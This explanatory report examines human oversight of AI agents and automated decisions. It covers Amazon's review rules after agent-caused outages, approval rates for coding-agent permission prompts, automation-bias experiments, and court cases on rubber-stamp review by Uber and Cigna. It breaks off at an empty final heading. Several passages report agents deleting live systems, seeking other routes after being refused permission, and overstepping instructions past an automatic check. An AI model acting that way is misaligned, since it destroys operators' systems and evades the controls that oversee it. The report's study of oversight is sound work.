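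Treadwell's internal documents describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect customers. Two people must review an engineer's work before any change. Engineers must also use an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system applies Amazon's central reliability rules. These requirements apply whether or not AI helped with the change, so Amazon could impose the reset and still truthfully deny having a special rule for people who use AI. In its published statements, the company has confirmed only an earlier safeguard, the "mandatory peer review for production access" that it added after the December outage.

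Senior approval might not have prevented either of the March outages that the documents describe. On 5 March the engineers already had an approval process and could deploy without using it. They could have skipped a senior engineer's approval just as easily, but deployment software that rejects changes without approval would have stopped them. In the wiki case, the engineer took advice from a tool and AI wrote no code, so the change might not have counted as "AI-assisted". The label could also cover nearly every change, because Amazon reportedly wants 80 per cent of its developers to use AI at least once a week.

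### What an approver would need to see

According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), reviewers' main difficulty is that they often don't know why a colleague made a change or how the surrounding system behaves. This problem gets worse when an agent did the work, because the engineer asking for approval may not know either.

Agents can also be wrong about the system they are changing. In June, Fortune (2026) described AWS research on agents that reason for too long without checking their environment. They make increasingly inaccurate assumptions about the system, then issue commands that act on them. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, gives two examples. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent to treat his live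 system as safe to delete. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review tools, described AI-generated code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's database.

An approver can't rely on reading the code. Before the December change, she would have needed the engineer's original request, the exact commands Kiro meant to run, what Kiro's role allowed, confirmation from AWS's own systems that the environment was live, a list of what depended on it, and a tested way to restore it. In the wiki case, the useful evidence was the source of the advice and the date somebody last updated it. Seniority helps because an experienced engineer would probably be alarmed by "delete and recreate" at once, but it helps much less if she receives only the agent's own summary.

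Careful human review finds problems that automatic checks miss. Nolan cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test.

### How many changes eight people can review

Reviews of this kind take time, and neither Amazon nor the press has published how many changes the reported rule would have covered. The numbers in this example are invented. A team has eight senior engineers who can each spend two hours a day on reviews, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. With $R$ reviewers, $T$ minutes a day each and $m$ minutes per review, the team's daily capacity is

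$$C = \frac{R \times T}{m} = \frac{8 \times 120}{30} = 32$$

The senior engineers can keep up with 28 changes a day, but then the team starts using agents more freely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let its agent work without asking permission at each step submit about 25 per cent more pull requests (packages of proposed changes). That increase would bring the team to 35 a day, and a doubling would bring it to 56.

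| Changes per day | Waiting after ten working days | Minutes per review if nothing waits |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 34 |
| 35 | 30 | 27 |
| 56 | 240 | 17 |

With more than 32 changes a day, either the queue grows or the reviews get shorter. At 56 changes a day, an engineer who submits one after two weeks will wait seven and a half working days for an answer. Managers notice such a delay at once, but they can't tell a 17-minute approval from a 30-minute one until something breaks, so most teams will probably shorten the reviews.

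Review capacity can also fall while the number of changes rises. Kamalı and colleagues cite research showing that AI-generated contributions go through more rounds of review than human-written ones. If the average review took 40 minutes, the team could review only 24 changes a day, fewer than it started with. Losing two of the eight reviewers would have the same effect. Quinn complains of such losses at Amazon, which laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026. Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so it's unclear how many reviewers left.

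Senior engineers also have other demands on their time. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30 per cent of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17 per cent of junior developers. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

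A company can avoid choosing between delay and cursory approval by requiring fewer approvals. Amazon's reset does this to some extent, because it applies to only 335 systems. But it also requires two reviews of each change, so 28 changes would need 56 reviews. It is unclear from the reports whether both reviewers must be senior. If only one must be, more people could do the other review.

### How often people say yes to a coding agent

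Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command or modify a file. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97 per cent. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic ran a more informative test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

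The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so engineers at Amazon might well do better. Anthropic also wanted to make the automatic check its default setting, which the result supports. Neither point easily explains the decline over a session, which is consistent with controlled studies of over-reliance on machines.

People behave quite differently when the agent shows them a whole plan, and they reject 39 per cent of plans. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but people do at least stop to read a plan. "Delete and recreate the environment" would have been easier to catch in a plan than late in a long series of individual commands.

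In March, Anthropic tested the automatic check on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and the check let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

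### Replacing approvals with limits

Three months after the retail outages, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued publicly against relying on repeated human approval and proposed alternatives, The Next Web reported. He said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and soon a poor one. He compared them to hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false ones, miss a real emergency.

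Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so logs show that an agent acted on a person's behalf, not that the person acted. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions. Each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which software narrows to suit the task. Amazon also tells agents why an action is forbidden. Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, keep trying to delete and recreate it, and look for another route when refused permission. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt production worked much better than just refusing permission. The example closely resembles the FT's account of what Kiro did in December.

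Brandwine still holds people responsible for what their agents do. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he said, "that's still my responsibility" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in removing human checkpoints, because its customers would then run more agents on AWS. He also relays a warning from IBM that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", presumably because the person who clicks "approve" takes the blame for a system that others designed.

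Brandwine's evidence is mostly analogy, but Anthropic's approval figures support his view of permission prompts. The figures are weaker evidence about a senior engineer who has half an hour and the right documents, because that engineer is doing a different job from the one Brandwine criticises.

His alternatives also depend on people setting the limits correctly, and by Amazon's account the December outage happened because somebody hadn't. An agent's permissions need an owner who approves them, reviews them when the agent changes and has to explain them afterwards. That owner makes a few large decisions a year instead of dozens a day, so has time to review each one properly. Making the engineer who deploys the agent responsible for everything doesn't achieve this, because that engineer may have had no say over the role, the wiki or the tool. If a log entry shows that an agent acted on behalf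 of Eric, it should also show who gave the agent permission to delete a live system.

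## Experiments on why reviewers approve too easily

Brandwine's warning about repeated approvals rested mostly on analogy, but psychologists have run controlled experiments on a closely related weakness, automation bias, since the 1990s. They divide it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice even though better evidence contradicts it.

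Either error can close an AI incident too early. Suppose the pharmacy chain's monitoring software has raised no alerts for three weeks, but it doesn't check every conversation. A manager who closes the case because there were no alerts may be making an omission error. If she relies on an AI-written summary that the vendor's filter works, and signs off despite having a transcript that shows it failing, she makes a commission error.

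### A flight simulator with a faulty adviser

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that measured both errors. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight short flights. Half the students had only the instruments, and the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told the second group that the instruments were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate.

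By design, the aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65 per cent), although the correct reading was on the same screen.

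The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But it concentrated their errors on the events where it failed. This is a concern for incident review, because the incidents that most need a person are often the ones the software missed or misjudged.

The aid announced 94 per cent of events. The students who used it relied on it even though they guessed that it had announced only about 81 per cent, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain the result. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" probably does little to help a reviewer who already knows this.

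Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer's honest recollection may therefore be poor evidence of what she checked, and a log of the files she opened would be better.

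### Checking an answer after seeing it

Reviewers today are more likely to face a well-written argument than a flashing prompt. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people evaluated a chatbot's answers to questions outside their expertise. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Here, participants reasonably believed that the chatbot was usually right, because the researchers had told them so.

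In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent. The chatbot's own answers were right for three of the four questions, so participants would have done slightly better, at 75 per cent, by copying it.

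The cases that matter for oversight are the 192 in which the chatbot was wrong, one for each participant. People reached the right answer in 72 of them, or 38 per cent. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. By that count, participants exposed about one in five of the chatbot's mistakes through their own questioning.

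Half of the participants had first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it helped when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Reading both sides also made participants' final probability estimates less accurate. A possible bonus of £6 had no detectable effect.

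The second study allowed much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Before the research, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without the suggestions.

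After doing the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

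An incident reviewer could easily do the same. Suppose an AI-written report blames the pharmacy's outdated leaflet library. The reviewer confirms that the library was outdated and becomes more confident that she can close the case. But the provider had also updated the model that weekend, and nothing she checked rules out the update as the cause. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert, which is a reason to be wary of checklists written by the system under review or by its vendor.

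Ten other people did the same task with web searches and no AI, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. The group is too small to prove much, but seeing the AI's answer first may hold back the best reviewers.

### Professionals who overrule the machine

Reviewers can also reject sound advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional made 12 decisions about which of two applicants to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether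 they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed its recommendations as readily as those with the fair AI followed theirs.

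Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Evidently, a biased system can influence decisions even when people don't trust it much. Frequent overrides also don't prove to a company that its oversight is good, since the professionals overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

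In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Someone asked to close an incident that is costing the company money may be tempted to do the same. Participants also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends both.

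### Three months of reading transcripts

Most experiments are too short to show what happens when oversight becomes part of somebody's job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for a three-month lecture period. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on its behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and collected four rounds of questionnaires.

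The tutors found the work repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". They disagreed about how the assistant should behave. Above all, they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before it affected students.

In week nine the researchers made six changes. They let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, but only once. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page but still doubted that their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing link between a reviewer's work and the system's behaviour.

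The study did not count the errors that tutors caught, so it can't show that boredom made them careless. Tutors liked the filter, but it might have made oversight worse, since they used it to pick the conversations that interested them. A company that copied the filter would still need to assign some conversations at random.

Volume is also a problem. In earlier workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The paper adopts four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (a reviewer must not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. The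 first two resemble the authority and competence in the test of meaningful review, but that test doesn't include motivation, so a bored reviewer with full authority and plenty of time could pass it.

### Experts doing their own work

Some evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate how easily reviewers approve AI recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in decisions such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker in the few studies that found it among experts doing realistic work.

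The 13 studies compared here differed in many ways, and none randomly assigned expertise. The survey's breakdown of the nine positive studies adds up to ten, so the exact split is unreliable. The explanation is still plausible, because an engineer who knows a system and will be woken at night if it fails again has reasons to check that a crowd worker lacks. She may also know things the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that its participants probably did well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest.

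Trained incident responders should therefore do better than the students and crowd workers, especially when they investigate faults in systems they run every day. There is less reason to expect this advantage when they decide whether to close an incident. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people lean on AI most when they must predict something from incomplete data. Closing an incident means predicting that the fault won't return, and a deployer often does this without access to the provider's model. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were also experts, and they had signs in the cockpit that could have corrected them, which a deployer may not have.

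### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the AI's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think instead of quickly accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation; a doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

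*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that cognitive forcing, which uses design to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation, reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most. Participants tended to like the designs they performed better with less.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which none of three forcing methods reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) points to work in which forcing made automation bias worse. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tried a gentler version, giving people only part of an explanation so they had to work out the rest. In tests with 264 and 210 participants, this reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no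 explanation, but a full explanation worked better.

The participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies also recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and many still moved towards its mistakes. Their first guesses were often close to chance, so they had little reason to stick to them. Judging first probably works only when the reviewer has enough evidence and knowledge to form a real opinion. To review a proposed closure, she would need to read raw transcripts and test results, write down the likely cause and whether she would close the case, and only then open the AI's summary.

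This method takes longer, and people may resent it. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate such friction better than consumers do. A company could limit the delay and resentment by using the method only for restarts and closures.

Making verification easier may help as much as making approval harder. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Adding more fluent reasoning to an incident report would not meet that condition, but linking each claim to the log entry behind it would.

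### Written reasons, rotation and second reviewers

Requiring written reasons could slow a reviewer down and let others assess the decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) argues that each important decision should include a statement of what would have changed it, because otherwise nobody can distinguish it from a rubber stamp. The pharmacy's manager might write, "I am closing this because pharmacists found no dangerous advice in 3,000 transcripts. One such answer would have kept it open." A colleague can check that explanation, unlike "Fix verified, risk acceptable."

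Lumbroso supports the idea with examples from his own projects, not with an experiment. He accepts that stating a condition doesn't prove sincerity. A reviewer can also invent a reason after deciding, or ask an AI to write one. In Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots, making them formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but a habit of careful checking could have caused both the sense of accountability and the better performance. A form may do little for someone who doesn't care about the answer, but it takes only a few minutes per case and is probably worth having for the record alone.

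*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating the people who oversee agents, training them to recognise their own tiredness, and giving them regular practice in the work they supervise. The practice responds to the old problem of people losing the skills they need to catch a machine's mistakes when the machine does the work for them. The paper doesn't test these proposals. The Claude Code testers provide some support for using rotation to address fatigue, because they refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. However, rotation loses context, since a fresh reviewer might not know that a similar alert came in last month.

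Adding a second reviewer did not reduce errors in the best-controlled test. Skitka repeated the flight simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only one pressed the buttons, and the other also had to do multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Telling students they must verify the aid's advice didn't help either, nor did adding "Verify" to every message.

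Training reduced only one of the two errors. Students who learned about both errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students given the standard instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Teaching people to question a machine's directives is apparently easier than teaching them to notice events it doesn't report.

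Independence probably matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of wrongly closed incidents. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 16 per cent ($0.4 \times 0.4$). If both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss the same 40 per cent, in which case the second review catches nothing the first missed. Skitka's pairs shared a screen and an adviser, so their mistakes may have been related. A better arrangement would give the second reviewer the raw evidence without the first reviewer's verdict, though this roughly doubles the time spent on each case.

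### Two reviewers who both approve 98 per cent

A company that tries any of these remedies needs a way to tell whether it worked. The approval rate won't show this.

Suppose engineers propose closing 1,000 incidents, and 20 of those closures are wrong because the fault is still there. One reviewer rejects 20 proposals at random. Since 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong, she catches $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$ wrong closures on average. Another reviewer examines the evidence and also rejects 20, of which 15 are wrong.

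| | Rejects at random | Examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closures approved | 980 (98%) | 980 (98%) |
| Wrong closures caught | 0.4 on average | 15 |
| Wrong closures approved | 19.6 on average | 5 |
| Sound closures rejected | 19.6 on average | 5 |

A manager who sees only the first row can't tell them apart. A target of, say, 5 per cent rejections would make things worse, because the first reviewer could meet it by rejecting 30 more at random.

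Rechecking rejected cases would quickly identify the first reviewer, since nearly all of her rejections were mistakes. But it wouldn't identify someone who rejects only the three most obvious errors and approves the other 17, because all three rejections would be correct. Rechecking approvals is slow, because a sample of 100 would contain only about two wrong closures from the first reviewer and an average of 0.5 from the second, so chance could easily hide the difference.

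Planted errors are more efficient. The company adds closures it knows are wrong to the normal queue and counts how many the reviewer rejects. If it plants ten, the random reviewer would catch 0.2 on average and the careful one 7.5. The careful reviewer would catch at least five about 98 per cent of the time, and the random one would do so less than once in a million tries. But ten are too few to rank good reviewers, because someone who catches 75 per cent of errors in the long run will still catch six or fewer about 22 per cent of the time.

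Skitka's team also measured automation bias by planting errors, using an aid that was made to fail, and Anthropic did the same by inserting dangerous commands into its testers' sessions. These were experiments, and a trial is still needed to show that routinely planting errors in the workplace makes reviewers more careful and doesn't just measure how careful they are.

Planted cases also have drawbacks. At 30 minutes a review, ten of them take five hours of a reviewer's time, and somebody has to write them convincingly. Reviewers may learn to spot the fakes or feel that their employer is trying to trick them, so it would be fairer to tell them that fakes exist without saying which cases they are. The company must also make sure that approving a fake doesn't switch off any real monitoring. It should keep tracking how many sound closures each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected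 everything would catch every planted error.

The method works only for cases with a clear right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where a provider and a deployer may reasonably disagree about what a fair result is. Without an agreed correct outcome, it is hard to show that a machine biased the reviewer, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Similarly, a planted closure can test whether a reviewer notices a transcript in which the fault recurs, but it can't easily test the reviewer's judgment of whether a remaining rate of one bad answer in 5,000 is tolerable.

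### From the laboratory to a real closure

None of these experiments had people close real AI incidents. Participants flew a simulated aircraft, answered questions about law and Lojban, chose between applicants, or read students' chats. Most had no manager waiting for their approval, no customers waiting for a service to be restored, and no part in building what they were judging. Those pressures could make reviewers more careful or more compliant, and the experiments don't show which.

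Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they may be in real reviews. The flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and Recchia and colleagues' chatbots were wrong a quarter of the time, whereas one closure in 50 is wrong in the example above. A reviewer who rarely finds an error may stop looking, so real detection rates could be lower than in the laboratory.

Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023, and some of their participants caught errors because the chatbot contradicted itself. Newer models contradict themselves less, so reviewers have fewer clues. The paper also cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger models, including when those models argued for a wrong answer.

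A company with enough incidents could run the missing experiment itself. It would randomly assign reviewers to see the proposed closure either before or after the raw evidence, plant the same wrong closures in both groups' queues, and count how many each group catches. Most deployers close too few incidents for this and would have to pool their cases with other companies, which means showing their incident files to outsiders.

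## Uber drivers and Cigna patients: when a human check is only a formality

Courts have also had to consider whether people who approve a machine's output actually decide anything. The ride-hailing company Uber closed drivers' accounts after software flagged them for fraud. The American health insurer Cigna refused to pay for medical tests after software found that the codes on a claim didn't match. In both cases an employee approved the outcome, and the people affected argued that this approval was only a formality. These cases concern decisions about individuals, so they apply to incident sign-off only by analogy.

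### Uber's two reviewers

Uber's risk team used software to look for signs of fraud, and Uber closed a driver's account only after two members of the team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. On paper this is a strong check, because either employee could have stopped the closure. A driver whose account was closed could no longer work through Uber.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made these decisions. In another ruling from early 2021, the same court treated Uber's closure of other drivers' accounts as fully automated. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week. Uber hadn't appeared in that case, so the judges heard nothing about its reviewers.

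On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the first dispute largely in the drivers' favour. It rejected Uber's argument that it had a "human in the loop". According to a summary by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, the reviews were "only a symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had closed the accounts without any personal contact with the drivers.

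The unanimity rule set how many people had to agree, but not what they had to look at. Suppose the software flags a driver for using two phones, when the driver had simply replaced a broken one. A call to the driver might clear this up, but two employees who see only the flag will probably both approve closing the account, and so would a third.

The classification mattered because the drivers wanted an explanation. EU law entitles people to information about the logic behind an automated decision, but the court read that right as covering only fully automated decisions. If the court had accepted Uber's reviewers as meaningful human involvement, Uber would not have owed the drivers this explanation. A company can therefore benefit from adding a reviewer who does nothing, so courts have good reason to examine what reviewers do.

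The court also refused to let Uber withhold the relevant information as a trade secret. Uber still didn't comply fully. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain the dismissal of two drivers, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the total covers 146 days of delay.

### Article 22, SCHUFA and the British wording

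The rule behind the Uber case is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to.

Whether the rule applies depends largely on the word "solely". Europe's data protection regulators say in their guidance that a company can't avoid the rule by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover three of the conditions for meaningful review (authority, competence and information) and leave time implicit.

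In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the human making the decision didn't work for the company that produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA wouldn't disclose how it had weighted her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court hearing the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

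The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA said it hadn't decided anything. By analogy, if a deployer restarts a system whenever its vendor's test tool shows a pass, the vendor has in effect made the decision. But the ruling doesn't set a threshold for "strongly". In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, recruiters and bankers often overruled a biased AI, but it still influenced their choices. A court might well decide that they had not drawn strongly on it.

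Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers may specify by regulation what does or doesn't qualify. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

The same Act loosened the rules, so companies may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people, let them contest the outcome and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In 2023, the drivers' union ADCU had complained that an earlier bill was dismantling the few protections workers had against automated decisions.

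In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its own rewording of Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate a decision. It keeps the word "solely", so it would still be unclear what counts as human involvement. In a new collective claim before the Dutch courts, a foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without any human involvement, according to a document published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

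### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims.

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum cited internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

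One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, who had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. The medical director who signed his denial letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that the investigation was full of errors. It described PxDx as "simple sorting technology" that involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. The company uses it for about 50 low-cost procedures, after the patient has received treatment, and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna also says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and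 receives no more than 50 at a time.

Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though Cigna is right that it's far from modern AI. The label hardly matters for judging the doctors' role, because a person can approve a lookup table's output as blindly as a language model's.

The 94 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, because it counts claims that the software approved without a doctor. Cigna's statement doesn't include the share of the remaining 6 per cent that doctors decided to pay, which is the number that would describe their work.

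### What 1.2 seconds permits

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. An adult reading 240 words a minute would read about five words per claim. Yet in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable coverage policy and other basic information. In 1.2 seconds, someone could glance at two codes but could hardly consult a policy. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests alone.

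Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. The monthly scorecards that ProPublica saw allow a rough check that doesn't depend on it. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays. If she had worked eight hours on every one of them and done nothing else, the most time she could have given each claim is

$$\frac{41 \times 8 \times 3600}{121{,}000} \approx 9.8 \text{ seconds}$$

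Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about these totals, but former Cigna doctors said the totals were counts of denials. Unless the totals are badly wrong, she could not have read many patient files.

Cigna allowed much more time for other reviews. According to a news article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether to pay. At that rate, 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of about 60 full-time doctors over those two months. Cigna used to pay many claims for these tests without checking them, because many of the tests cost only a few hundred dollars and a conventional denial could cost nearly as much to process.

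Some doctors found even four minutes too short. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), a former medical director, Debby Day, recalls a request for an epilepsy evaluation of a newborn. A nurse had listed the mother as the patient, a mistake that would almost certainly have led to a denial if Day had not corrected it. She says her bosses told her to work faster. Cigna maintains that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, but the scorecards counted how many PxDx cases each one had cleared, which could reward speed without rewarding denial itself.

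### What the court has decided so far

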